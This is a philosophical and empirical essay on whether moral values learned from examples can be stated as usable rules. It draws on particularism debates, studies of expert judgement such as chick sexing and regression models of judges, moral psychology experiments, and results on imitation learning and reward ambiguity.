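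*Holism* about reasons is the view that a reason for something in one case may be no reason for it in another, or even a reason against it. Dancy thinks this holds for all reasons, including reasons for belief. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he gives the example of something that looks red to you. Normally, its looking red is a reason to believe that it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. Dancy doesn't see why moral reasons would work differently. For instance, the fact that an act is illegal is sometimes a reason to do it, because the law is one that people should protest against.

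If holism is true, a simple list of good and bad features with fixed weights can't be the whole of morality. It is tempting to conclude that no principles can be, but that doesn't follow, as the garden shows. Suppose the gardener doesn't care about flowers in beds that she plans to dig up tomorrow. The reward function becomes

$$R = -a \times (\text{metres walked}) - b \times k \times (\text{flowers crushed})$$

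where $k$ is 0 if she is about to dig up the bed and 1 otherwise. Crushing a flower now counts against a path in one case and not in another, just as holism requires. The formula is only one symbol longer.

McKeever and Ridge have argued in several works, as has Pekka Väyrynen, that the way context affects reasons may itself follow rules. The principle "If you borrowed something, that is a reason to return it to the lender, unless the lender stole it" fits Dancy's example. McKeever and Ridge also argue that Kant, who was clearly not a particularist, can accept that reasons vary in this way. On their reading, he thinks that making someone happy counts in favour of an act only when the happiness is consistent with the moral law.

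Dancy replied that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". This is a reasonable objection to principles that are supposed to explain why acts are right. It matters less for whether a learned value can be stated, because a rule that is correct by accident would still identify the right acts.

A more practical worry is that the exceptions may never run out. Dancy considers the principle that having promised to do something is a reason to do it. It fails if the promised act is immoral, so a generalist adds a clause. It also fails if someone extracted the promise by force, which requires another clause. Dancy sees no obvious point at which this would stop, but he grants that people might eventually reach a very complex version to which they can think of no counterexample. He objects that this version isn't itself a reason to act. The reason is still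 just the promise, and the added clauses only guarantee that the promise counts as one. This may be a good defence of particularism as a theory of reasons, but it concedes most of what matters for whether values can be stated, because a complete guarantee would be an excellent usable statement if it weren't too long.

Other philosophers would rather leave the exceptions open than list them. Richard Holton reads "lying is wrong" as containing a hidden clause, "and that's it", meaning that no other principle overrides this one in this case. Mark Lance and Margaret Little read the same sentence as a claim about normal conditions, which don't hold in a bluffing game, where deception is part of the fun. McKeever and Ridge use *default principles*, which say that a feature counts as a reason unless something interferes. Such principles are short and plausibly true, but deciding whether anything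 interferes or whether conditions are normal takes much of the judgement that a code was supposed to replace.

McKeever and Ridge think that exceptionless principles, and not only defaults, must ultimately be available. They argue that someone with practical wisdom can handle a full range of new situations, and that this is possible only if a finite number of considerations matter and interact in regular ways. One reply is that nobody is that wise. If even the best moral judges sometimes fail in completely new situations, their more modest skill may not require exceptionless principles.

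Holism also makes it harder to say what demonstrations teach. If the same feature can count differently next time, as the stolen book shows, it is unclear why past cases should be any guide. Smith (2006), in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, worries that particularists who compare moral knowledge to perception may end up treating each case as cut off from all the others, so that the learner can only look hard at the new one. Dancy answers that experience teaches what *might* matter and how. An adolescent who comes to see why tact was important on one occasion knows what to look out for on later ones, even though tact won't always matter in the same way. He compares this to knowing the word "and", which does different jobs in "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher", and has no core meaning that a speaker must learn first. This is plausible, but it assumes that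 the ways a feature can matter are orderly enough to learn, and Dancy's critics think a principle would describe exactly this order.

### The argument from patterns

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith developed this thought into an argument against particularism. Their *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) starts from the way factual information changes moral judgements. We hear that someone broke a promise and think she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and we change our minds. Later still we learn that many more people died as a result, and we change them back. The three philosophers conclude that moral words must track some pattern in the facts. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, reconstructs their reasoning, which comes to this:

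1. People learn a word such as "right" from a finite number of examples.
2. They can then apply it to new cases, and they do so fairly consistently.
3. If right acts had nothing in common that someone could describe in non-moral terms, the examples would give learners nothing to go on, and their success would be a mystery.
4. So right acts share a descriptive pattern, and learners latch on to it.
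5. If so, a principle connects that pattern with rightness, and particularists are wrong to say that there is no such principle.

The pattern needn't be simple. Wittgenstein observed that games seem to have no single feature in common, only overlapping resemblances. Perhaps chess and draughts share one feature $F_1$, draughts and tennis share $F_2$, and tennis and football share $F_3$. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that all four then do have something in common, which is having $F_1$ or $F_2$ or $F_3$. This is better than the trivial observation that each of them is chess, draughts, tennis or football, because the features can also be used to classify other games.

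Their second argument doesn't depend on learning. They think it is a platitude that words apply to things because of how the things are. This is why people who defend abortion have to explain why they oppose infanticide, and why people who call contraception unnatural have to explain why they don't object to glasses. If right acts shared no descriptive pattern, it would be incredible that we apply the same word to all of them and to nothing else.

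Particularists who reject the conclusion believe that morality is *shapeless*, meaning that the acts a moral word applies to have nothing in common that can be described in non-moral terms. Tsu defends them by collecting other explanations of how people learn concepts. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people identify a robin as a bird faster than they identify a penguin as one, which suggests that they learn what typical birds are like rather than a feature that all birds share. John Horty's work on reasoning suggests that people learn defaults, such as that birds fly, and give them up when they hear that a particular bird is a penguin.

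These accounts are evidence against a single shared feature, but they may still rely on a pattern. "Count it as a bird if it resembles a robin closely enough" is a pattern, and someone could write it down by specifying what counts as resemblance and how much is enough. A default together with its exceptions is also a pattern that could be written down.

Tsu takes a reply from McDowell's later work that is harder to answer, which is that perhaps the acts are united by how people respond to them. Tsu's example is an elderly man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. Someone who grew up in China may see at once that this is filial piety, while an outsider who has watched the dance several times and knows what the performances have in common still has no idea why the word applies. If kindness is like this, a learner has to acquire a point of view. Jackson, Pettit and Smith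 could say that facts about how people respond are also facts, so the pattern still exists but includes our responses. That may be true, but stating the pattern would then require describing the responses of a whole community.

Tsu also questions the platitude by pointing out that people use the word "jade" consistently for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemistry. He dismisses "either jadeite or nephrite" as a trivial pattern that no generalist should want. A jeweller might disagree, because a list of two entries works well as a rule for sorting stones, though a list of two million would not. If a moral rule of this form is useless, it is because of its length, not its use of "or".

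Tsu claims only that the pattern argument isn't compelling, not that morality is shapeless. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, doubts that much would follow even if it were. He distinguishes the claim that no non-moral pattern is part of the *meaning* of a word like "cruel" from the much stronger claim that cruel acts share no such pattern. Particularists usually support shapelessness with examples like kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party. All of these can be cruel, and it is hard to say what they have in common without using the word "cruel". But that difficulty supports only the weaker claim, because knowing what a word means doesn't usually tell people everything about the things it applies to.

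Väyrynen adds that the difficulty isn't special to morality. Nobody can easily say what all painful things have in common without using "painful" or a similar word, and he finds the same problem with some terms biologists use for anatomical structures. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, give the example of tin openers. Every tin opener is a physical object, but physics has no way of grouping them together. Most people understand "a tool for opening tins", though, so whether a pattern looks shapeless depends partly on which words the writer may use. Particularists and their opponents are arguing about statements in non-moral terms, but a usable statement doesn't have to be limited to such terms. If the reader already understands "promise" and "cruel", a sentence containing those words may guide her very well.

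### Patterns with no short statement

People on both sides tend to run together three claims:

- Right acts share a pattern.
- Someone could write the pattern down at some length.
- Someone could write it down briefly enough for a person to use.

Väyrynen notes that a pattern too complex for anyone to state or grasp would still be a pattern, so particularists can't establish shapelessness by pointing to complexity. Even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith show that a pattern exists, it may be too complex to use as a moral code.

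Even if a pattern of moral verdicts can be written down, it may have no short statement. Suppose the moral status of an act depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether anyone made a promise. There are then $2^{20}$ possible cases, or about a million, and a table that gives each case one of two verdicts can state any pattern. But there are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ ways to fill in the table and fewer than $2^{1000}$ statements shorter than 1,000 binary digits, so nearly all the patterns have no statement that short.

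Nobody could learn a randomly filled table of verdicts from a few hundred examples, because those examples would reveal nothing about the rest. Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that a pattern people can learn has to be special in some way, but it may be special only relative to the learner. Children bring human emotions and a human sense of similarity to the examples they see. A pattern that is easy to learn with that background could take volumes to spell out for a reader without it. McDowell's appeal to shared forms of life is therefore relevant even if he is wrong that no code exists.

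Artificial neural networks can learn patterns that nobody has stated. In the 1990s Paul Churchland argued that people recognise cruelty and courage far better than they can define them, and that networks help to explain how. Dancy suggested that networks might show how someone could learn morality from cases without using principles. Marcello Guarini tested this in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006). He trained small networks on short descriptions of people killing others or letting them die, with a motive or a consequence attached. Each description came with a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable, but Guarini gave the networks no moral principles. They then classified many new cases correctly.

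Guarini thought his networks showed that some non-trivial classification is possible without consulting principles. But people also *reclassify* cases. When they notice that two of their verdicts don't fit together, they look for the difference that matters and revise one of them. Guarini argued that principles best explain how people do this.

His experiment is weaker evidence for particularism than it may seem. It used only a few dozen cases built from a small set of elements, so the verdict for every combination could be written out. A network trained without a rule may still behave exactly as a short rule would require. Larger networks better support the claim that the pattern has no short statement, but they don't support the claim that there is no pattern, since a printout of the weights would state it in full.

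Networks also help answer an objection to the pattern argument. Jay Garfield objected that people can learn only short, clear patterns, and Tsu adds that Jackson, Pettit and Smith need to explain how anyone could learn a pattern that nobody can put into words. Training a network provides such an explanation, at least in outline. So the example Dancy hoped would help particularists also helps their opponents, provided those opponents stop requiring the pattern to be short. None of this shows that a learner picks up the right pattern, since a network trained on a bigot's verdicts would also acquire a pattern.

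### Whether uncodifiable morality is out of reach for machines

If morality cannot be codified and computers run on code, it may seem that no computer could be moral. *Can Machines Act Ethically?* (2025), a chapter in the collection *Wittgenstein and Artificial Intelligence*, uses McDowell's paper to address the question in its title. It emphasises that uncodifiability conflicts with the ordinary thought that acting rationally means acting consistently, and therefore according to a rule. McDowell rejects this thought as a prejudice.

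McDowell's argument that morality can't be codified doesn't show that computers can't learn it because they run on code. The code that runs a neural network specifies how to multiply and add numbers, not how to act, and it can stay the same while the network learns to approve of quite different acts. Wittgenstein's point about rules applies to arithmetic as much as to kindness, yet pocket calculators add 2 without sharing our form of life. McDowell could reply that a calculator only behaves like someone who understands addition. He discusses a person who writes 1002, 1004 but feels detached from what he is doing, as if habit had taken over from his reason, and McDowell evidently thinks that something is missing there. On that view the machine would lack understanding, but this might not matter to someone who wanted only reliably kind behaviour from it.

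In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Ruth Groff and John Symons argue that there is also a limit on how well a machine can behave. They grant for the sake of argument that a machine trained on praiseworthy decisions could become as good as a nice teenager, with reliable habits that usually produce the right act. But they argue that it could never have *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for the practical wisdom that tells a mature adult when to break a rule and what to do instead. Suppose you have promised to water a colleague's geraniums, and then get your only chance to hear a band you have wanted to see all your life. A nice teenager may insist on keeping the promise, while some adults would say that breaking it is forgivable. Groff and Symons doubt that a machine could judge whether the promise or the concert matters more.

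Groff and Symons deny that practical wisdom is hard to write as a rule because the rule would be too long. They say the rule is very short: do what a person with practical wisdom would do. Like "Take the path a considerate person would take", this leaves all the judgement to the reader. So they may well be right that nobody can write a short, usable rule for practical wisdom. But that doesn't mean a machine can't learn it, since machines learn many things that nobody has written down as rules.

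They try to close this gap by arguing that a trained machine can act only on probabilities derived from its training examples or on rules its designers supplied. They imagine a system trained on examples of respect for persons and on examples of fairness, and ask how it would decide which principle to apply. If a third set of examples settled that, something else might have to rank the third set. But engineers could instead include cases in which respect and fairness conflict, each with a wise person's verdict, and train the system on all the cases together. A robot can learn in this way how many metres a flower is worth, without being taught separately how to rank metres and flowers. Human wisdom also comes from experience of particular cases, as Aristotle himself says, so dependence on past cases can't be what prevents a machine from being wise.

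Groff and Symons could reply that promises and once-in-a-lifetime concerts, unlike metres and flowers, don't belong on a common scale. That is a serious problem for a designer writing a reward function by hand. It is less serious for a system that learns from verdicts, because its only task is to match them, even when the considerations behind them have nothing in common. Finding the verdicts is harder, since wise people may disagree about the geraniums.

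Groff and Symons acknowledge that Kantians and utilitarians, who don't need their distinction between good habits and practical wisdom, will find little of their argument conclusive. Even for Aristotelians, part of the conclusion is true by definition. Groff and Symons describe phronesis as a power that can't be captured in regular sequences of situation and response, so a machine that agreed with wise adults in every new conflict still wouldn't have it. Their prediction that trained machines will stay at the level of a nice teenager is more informative, because it could turn out to be false. One test would be to give a machine conflicts unlike those in its training and check whether it agrees with thoughtful adults about as often as they agree with each other.

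## Experiments with human experts and moral judges

Psychologists have tested whether a skill learned from examples can be stated in a usable form by writing a statement of it and giving that to novices who never saw the examples. They have also asked people how they make decisions and compared the answers with their choices. Most of this work concerns judgements about chicks, psychiatric patients and rented homes, but a few experiments test moral judgement directly.

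### A page of instructions for sexing chicks

Egg producers separate male chicks from females soon after hatching to avoid feeding birds that will never lay. The sexes look almost identical at that age. A professional sexer opens the chick's vent, examines a pinhead-sized bump called the bead for about half a second, and sorts about 1,000 birds an hour with more than 98% accuracy. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) interviewed five professionals who had learned by sexing live chicks while experts checked their answers. The five estimated that they had needed two or three months to reach 95% accuracy and between two and six years to reach their best.

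Philosophers like the example of chicken sexing because sexers often can't say how they distinguish male chicks from female ones. Horsey's *The art of chicken sexing* cites a sexer whose colleague saw nothing there and still knew the bird was a cockerel. This looks like a clear case of what Polanyi called knowing more than we can tell, or what Annas would call a knack.

Biederman and Shiffrar observed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed about 55 million chicks in 50 years. They gave him 18 published pictures, nine of each sex, and asked him to circle the areas that mattered. In those areas, they noticed that the genital bead bulges outwards in males and is flat or hollow in females. When they sketched the shapes for Carlson, he agreed that this was the difference. He had shown them where to look, and they worked out a general description of the difference, although some sexers already called males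 "round" and females "pointy".

The analysts turned this into a one-page instruction sheet. Readers first find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture, then look between the ends of the lobes or slightly above. The chick is male if the swelling there is round like a watermelon, and female if it is flat, or pointed like an upside-down pine tree. Students and university staff with no experience sorted the 18 pictures by intuition. Some of them then read the sheet for about a minute and sorted the pictures again in a new order.

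| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet in between | 60.5% correct | 84% correct |
| Novices who got no instructions | 59.0% correct | 54.1% correct |
| Professionals (one attempt) | 72% correct | |

After reading the sheet, the instructed novices also tended to misjudge the same pictures as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy on each picture rose from .21 to .82, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This is better evidence than the novices' accuracy that the sheet describes roughly what professionals do, because novices using a different method would probably have misjudged different pictures.

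So a skill that experts struggle to explain could be stated briefly enough for novices to use. But the novices couldn't have worked at a hatchery, where sexers handle live birds and decide in half a second. The professionals scored only 72% partly because the pictures came from a collection of rare and difficult types, and partly because a picture doesn't show how the bead moves under pressure. Sexers spend most of their training years learning rare types, and Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that they recognise these one by one when the simple contrast fails. One sexer counted 45 types of each sex, so a complete statement of the skill might have to include pictures of them all.

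Biederman and Shiffrar found the contrast by studying the same 18 pictures they used in the test. Only the novices were seeing the pictures for the first time, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the sheet works on new chicks.

Horsey gives a reason to expect that analysts will find describable features in other skills of this sort. People asked whether a word names a flower sometimes accept "rows", which suggests that they turn letters into sounds without noticing, even though they feel that they take in whole words at a glance. Horsey concludes that expert recognition also relies on separate features, even when it feels like seeing the whole at once. Finding those features may still be hard. When Britain needed to train aircraft spotters in 1940, the enthusiasts who could already identify aircraft had no idea how to teach the skill, and the training centres had to proceed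 partly by trial and error.

Moral judgement is harder to test in this way. If two chick sexers disagree, they can cut the chick open and check. Biederman and Shiffrar therefore knew which verdicts were correct and could look for a feature that matched them. Someone writing instructions for kindness can only compare them with the verdicts of people who seem kind.

### Fitting a formula to a judge

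Many judgements depend on several features, and the hard part is weighing them. Psychologists often describe such judgements with a weighted sum, like the gardener's reward function. In 1923 Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, suggested that such a formula could reveal what was in a corn judge's mind.

Suppose an admissions officer rates four applicants out of 100 on the basis of an exam score and a grade average.

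| Exam score | Grade average | Officer's rating | Formula's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 | 3.3 | 40 | 42 |
| 650 | 3.7 | 64 | 62 |
| 750 | 3.3 | 54 | 52 |
| 750 | 3.7 | 70 | 72 |

The two applicants with 750 in the exam average 62, and the two with 650 average 52. A hundred exam points are therefore worth 10 rating points. Similarly, the applicants with better grades average 67 and the others 47, so 0.4 of a grade point is worth 20. The overall average is 57, which gives

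$$\text{rating} = 57 + 0.1 \times (\text{exam} - 700) + 50 \times (\text{grades} - 3.5)$$

These weights make the squared differences between the formula's scores and the officer's as small as possible. Real studies use the same method, called linear regression, with more attributes and many more cases. The formula can also score applicants the officer has never seen. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives the example of two applicants whom most people would struggle to compare, one with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. The officer's formula gives them 52 and 65.

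Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, fitted formulas like this to the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists, who had each rated 861 patients from least to most psychotic using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. The psychologists believed that reading these scores properly required attention to how they combined, which a weighted sum leaves out. Still, the average correlation between the psychologists' ratings and their own formulas was .77.

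Goldberg then compared both with the patients' actual diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated with the diagnoses at .28, and the typical formula's at .31. The formula was more accurate than the psychologist in 86% of the comparisons. When Goldberg fitted each formula to only a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, it was still more accurate in 72%.

Goldberg fitted the formula to the psychologist's ratings, not to the diagnoses, but it could still be more accurate than the psychologist because people are inconsistent. Suppose the officer's ratings drift by about five points with his mood. If his formula gives two applicants 65 and 60, he may put them in the opposite order on a bad day, while the formula always ranks them the same way. As long as his weights are roughly sensible and his moods are unrelated to how students turn out, removing the drift makes the predictions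 better. Goldberg's results for the whole group fit this explanation. The average ratings of all 29 psychologists had a correlation of .35 with the diagnoses, while a formula fitted to those averages had a correlation of only .33. Averaging had already cancelled most of the random error, so the formula had little left to remove.

But the officer may sometimes depart from his formula for a good reason. In the table, he gave both applicants with uneven records two points more than the formula did. This might be chance, or he might see promise in people with one outstanding strength, which a weighted sum of these two attributes can't express. Psychologists separate the two possibilities with an equation from 1964:

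$$r = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Here $r$ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between his ratings and the outcomes. $R_e$ is how well the best weighted sum predicts the outcomes, $R_s$ is how well the judge's own formula predicts his ratings, and $G$ is how closely the two formulas agree. $C$ measures whether the judge departs from his formula in the same cases where the outcomes depart from the best weighted sum. The judge's formula, used in his place, has an accuracy of $G R_e$.

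With Goldberg's averages ($G = .68$, $R_e = .46$, $R_s = .77$, $C = .08$), the first term is .24 and the second is about .05, which add up to roughly the psychologists' .28. So the psychologists seem to have had a little skill that their formulas missed, which added about .05 to their accuracy. However, their inconsistency lowered it by about .07, the difference between the formula's .31 and .24.

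Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) collected results of this kind for 259 tasks from 78 papers. (The published version, from 2008, covers 249 tasks.) The judges' accuracy averaged .55, and their formulas' accuracy would have averaged .64. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the second number by assuming the judges were perfectly consistent, and they warn that a real test requires new cases.

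Their figures for $C$ are more relevant to tacit knowledge, averaging .17 in tasks with experts and .03 in tasks with novices. $C$ was also higher when people had to find the relevant features themselves than when experimenters listed them (.13 against .03). The experts were apparently using information that the analysts hadn't recorded, or combining features in ways that a weighted sum misses. An analyst with a longer list of features might capture some of this, so it isn't necessarily impossible to state.

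#### Whether the weights are the judge's own

Dawes gives a reason to be cautious about interpreting a formula's success. In one of his studies, a committee at the University of Oregon had rated applicants for graduate school, and teaching staff later rated the students. The two sets of ratings correlated at .19, although he could make this comparison for only 23 of the 111 students. A formula fitted to the committee's ratings correlated with the later ratings at .25. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan then tried random weights, with the one constraint that better exam scores and grades counted in an applicant's favour. The average correlation was .39 with these weights and .48 with equal weights.

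Many different weights give similar rankings, so the committee's formula didn't need good weights to succeed. Dawes points out that if $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated, $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ have a correlation of .80, although the first counts $Y$ double and the second counts $X$ double. A formula could therefore predict a judge fairly well but be wrong about which attribute the judge cares about more. The two formulas differ when one attribute is high and the other low, which is also when people most want to know someone's priorities.

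Dawes also says that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded various features and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings didn't predict how long patients would live, but the recorded features did once a regression formula combined them. The formula replaced the doctors' weighing of the features, but it still needed an expert at a microscope to record them, so someone with no medical training couldn't have used it. The chick instructions helped novices by telling them what to look at and leaving almost nothing to weigh.

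These results count against the Dreyfuses' view that a short rule extracted from an expert should do noticeably worse than the expert. The Dreyfuses could reply that someone with an accuracy of .28 is not an expert. Critics often told Dawes that he had tested the wrong judges, and he answered that nobody ever produced the right ones. He knew of one published exception, in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the firms on average, and the formulas extracted from their judgments were right about 72%. When Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios used in the formulas, most of the formulas beat the officers, but this improvement depended on an analyst who knew how to prepare the data.

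### Asking people how they chose

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) made many psychologists doubt that people can describe their own decisions. In one study, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one furthest to the right almost four times as often as the one furthest to the left. When asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people mostly explain their choices with common theories about why anyone would make them, which an outsider could apply equally well.

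Ben Newell and David Shanks later objected that position may have affected shoppers' choices only indirectly. If shoppers went from left to right and kept the latest pair unless it seemed worse than the one before, then a shopper who said she had compared quality was describing what she did.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested people on choices between options that really differed. Participants made 100 choices, each between two homes to rent. Each home had nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted each person's choices. A third study used films instead of homes, and participants had to watch the trailer for one of the films they had picked.

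The average correlation between reported and fitted weights was .80 and .86 in the two studies with homes and .57 in the study with films. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which made their reports easy to get right, but the averages were still .75 and .82 when these people were excluded. The researchers had also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes. Their average guess was .44, and senior faculty guessed .32.

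Morris and colleagues tested whether people were merely applying common theories, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect, by showing each participant's choices to an observer who was paid for accuracy. The observers' correlations were lower than the participants' by .17 for homes and .25 for films. Participants therefore knew something about their own choices that observers couldn't work out just by looking at them. Participants were worse at reporting their *method*, such as whether they had looked only at the most important attribute. Only 35% to 47% described it entirely correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

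These findings don't directly contradict the stocking study. A shopper wouldn't consider being on the right a reason to buy a pair of stockings, whereas the size of a home is a good reason to rent it. People may be able to report the considerations they weigh and still miss influences they wouldn't recognise as reasons. If so, a gardener could tell us that she avoids crushing flowers without realising that she also tends to turn left out of habit.

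Morris and colleagues also made reporting easier than usual. They told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and they supplied a list of attributes, so participants only had to give each one a number. A chick sexer given the words "bead" and "convex" might do well too. The participants were reporting their own preferences, not a standard learned from watching others, so the experiment doesn't show that people can describe values learned from demonstrations. Morris and other researchers have since used the same design on language models, which they can first train to give each attribute a particular weight.

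### Moral principles that people follow but may not mention

Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser compared moral verdicts with explanations in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (2006). They tested three principles:

- Action: harming someone by doing something is worse than causing the same harm by failing to act.
- Intention: harming someone as a means to a goal is worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect.
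- Contact: harming someone by touching them is worse than causing the same harm without touching them.

A standard pair of cases illustrates the intention principle. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a loop of track. In one version, a heavy object on the loop stops the trolley, and a man standing in front of the object dies. In the other, there is no object, and the man's body stops the trolley. His death is a side effect in the first version and a means of saving the five in the second.

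Visitors to a website rated how permissible the harm was in pairs of cases that differed in only one of these ways. On average, their ratings followed all three principles. The researchers then asked people who had rated the two cases in a pair differently to explain why. They counted an explanation as adequate if it named a real difference between the cases and gave it as the reason. About four in five people gave an adequate explanation for the action principle, about three in five for contact, and only about a third for intention. Some people who noticed the role of contact didn't think it should matter.

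The researchers could state the intention principle briefly, but most of the judges didn't state it. The researchers had an advantage, though, because they had written the cases to differ in exactly that way. The principle also describes average ratings, so it doesn't necessarily determine any particular person's verdict. The difference between the three principles suggests that whether people can state their moral values depends on the value. People often mention whether someone acted or stood by when they discuss blame, but the difference between a means and a side effect is harder to put into words. The study doesn't show where the principles came from. Hauser suspected an inborn moral faculty, similar to the one that some linguists propose for grammar, in which case examples would have played a smaller part.

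#### Moral dumbfounding

Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy reported a more dramatic failure in *Moral Dumbfounding* (2000). They told students about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students thought this was wrong. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out. Many eventually admitted that they couldn't explain their view, but they didn't change it.

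Daniel Jacobson objected that the students had good reasons which the interviewer wrongly dismissed. Julie and Mark took a risk, and a risky act can be wrong even if it happens to turn out well, as with driving home drunk. Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman (2015) found that many participants didn't believe the siblings would come to no harm. Others thought incest was wrong in itself. Once the researchers set aside everyone who accepted either kind of reason, hardly anyone seemed dumbfounded.

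Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied that ticking a reason on a list doesn't show that the reason led to the verdict. They asked participants to give reasons in their own words first, and checked whether those who appealed to possible harm did so in other situations. Few participants passed both checks, and some dumbfounding remained. Their criticism of Royzman's method seems fair, although people may apply a sincere reason inconsistently.

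Either way, dumbfounding is weak evidence that moral values can't be stated. The students couldn't justify their verdict with a deeper principle, but the rule "Sex between siblings is wrong" is short, and a stranger could apply it to new cases without sharing the students' feelings.

### Learning a moral rule from a few examples

None of these studies controlled what people had learned from. The philosopher Shaun Nichols taught adults new rules by example, in experiments he later collected in *Rational Rules* (2021). He wanted to explain why people judge doing harm more harshly than allowing it, even though parents rarely explain the distinction.

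Imagine a child who sees people get scolded for dropping litter. The rule could be narrow, forbidding people to drop litter, or wide, also forbidding them to leave other people's litter lying around. Suppose there are five common ways to break the narrow rule and ten to break the wide one. If examples turn up at random among the possible violations, any particular example has a chance of 1/5 under the narrow rule and 1/10 under the wide one. After three examples of dropping litter, the ratio is

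$$\frac{(1/5)^3}{(1/10)^3} = 8$$

A child who began with no preference between the two rules should now think the narrow one eight times as likely as the wide one. If the wide rule were true, it would be a suspicious coincidence that nobody got scolded for leaving litter. But a single scolding for leaving litter would rule out the narrow rule.

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols and colleagues (2016) gave participants examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule and then asked about new cases. When every example involved someone bringing about an outcome, participants generally thought that merely allowing it was fine. When some examples involved allowing the outcome, they usually applied the rule to both. This is roughly what the calculation predicts, except that a single example was enough to make people favour the narrow rule, while the calculation favours it by only two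 to one.

Ayars and Nichols (2017) suggested that people expect a new rule to forbid causing an outcome but not allowing it, because most of the rules they already know work that way. Participants who were first taught three rules that forbade both were more likely to think that the next rule did too.

Nichols chose rules that fit into a sentence, so the experiments don't show that ordinary morality consists of such rules. But they do weaken McDowell's argument that a few cases give a pupil too little evidence to have plausibly extracted a general formula. Three examples can be enough if the learner is choosing between two candidate rules. McDowell could reply that the learner needs a sense of which rules are worth considering, and that this sense comes from a shared form of life. Ayars and Nichols's results suggest that people acquire at least part of it from earlier examples.

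## Mathematical results on what demonstrations determine

Nichols's participants could pick a rule after three examples because they already had expectations about which rules were likely. Mathematicians have worked out what a learner with fewer expectations still cannot determine from unlimited examples.

### What copying fixes

Suppose a gardener walks a path between two flower beds a thousand times and never steps off it. A robot trained on her trips by behavioural cloning can learn precisely how she walks the path, but the trips contain no example of what to do in the middle of a bed. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that even unlimited records of an optimal demonstrator reveal her policy only in the situations she visits.

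This gap costs more on long tasks. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell considered a task of $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and a cloned policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert meets. They proved that

$$\text{cost of the clone} \le \text{cost of the expert} + \epsilon T^2$$

The square arises because one mistake can lead to many more. The robot makes its first mistake at step $t$ with a probability of at most $\epsilon$. It is then among the flowers, where it has no examples to follow, so in the worst case it tramples something on every remaining step. Adding up the possible times of the first mistake gives

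$$\epsilon\,[T + (T-1) + \dots + 1] = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

which is never more than $\epsilon T^2$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, a walk of 100 steps could cost about 5 points more than the gardener's, and a walk of 200 steps about 20 points more. If the robot could get back onto the path straight after each mistake, the extra cost would be only $\epsilon T$, or 0.1 and 0.2.

Ross and Bagnell later worked with Geoffrey Gordon on a method in which the expert also says what to do in situations the learner has reached. When mistakes are recoverable, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's grows only in proportion to $T$. A gardener who occasionally stumbles into the bed would help for a similar reason, because she also shows how to get out. Skalse and colleagues point out that a demonstrator who takes every action with nonzero probability eventually visits every situation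 she can reach, so unlimited data determine her policy in all of them.

### Rewards that fit the same choices

Even when an engineer knows the gardener's policy, the reward behind it is ambiguous. In a smaller garden, the left path takes 3 steps, while the right path takes 5 and crosses flowers. Two simple reward functions explain why the gardener goes left.

| Reward function | Left, 3 steps | Right, 5 steps over flowers | Left, lengthened to 7 steps |
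|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per step | −3 | −5 | −7 |
| −10 for crossing flowers | 0 | −10 | 0 |

If a builder lengthens the left path to 7 steps, the first reward function favours the right path and the second still favours the left, so the gardener's next trip will rule one of them out. The engineer can learn more by lengthening the left path until the gardener switches. If she still goes left at 14 steps but goes right at 16, crossing the flowers is as bad for her as 9 to 11 extra steps, assuming nothing else matters. Doubling both penalties would not change her choices, but this ambiguity is harmless because the doubled reward ranks everything in the same order.

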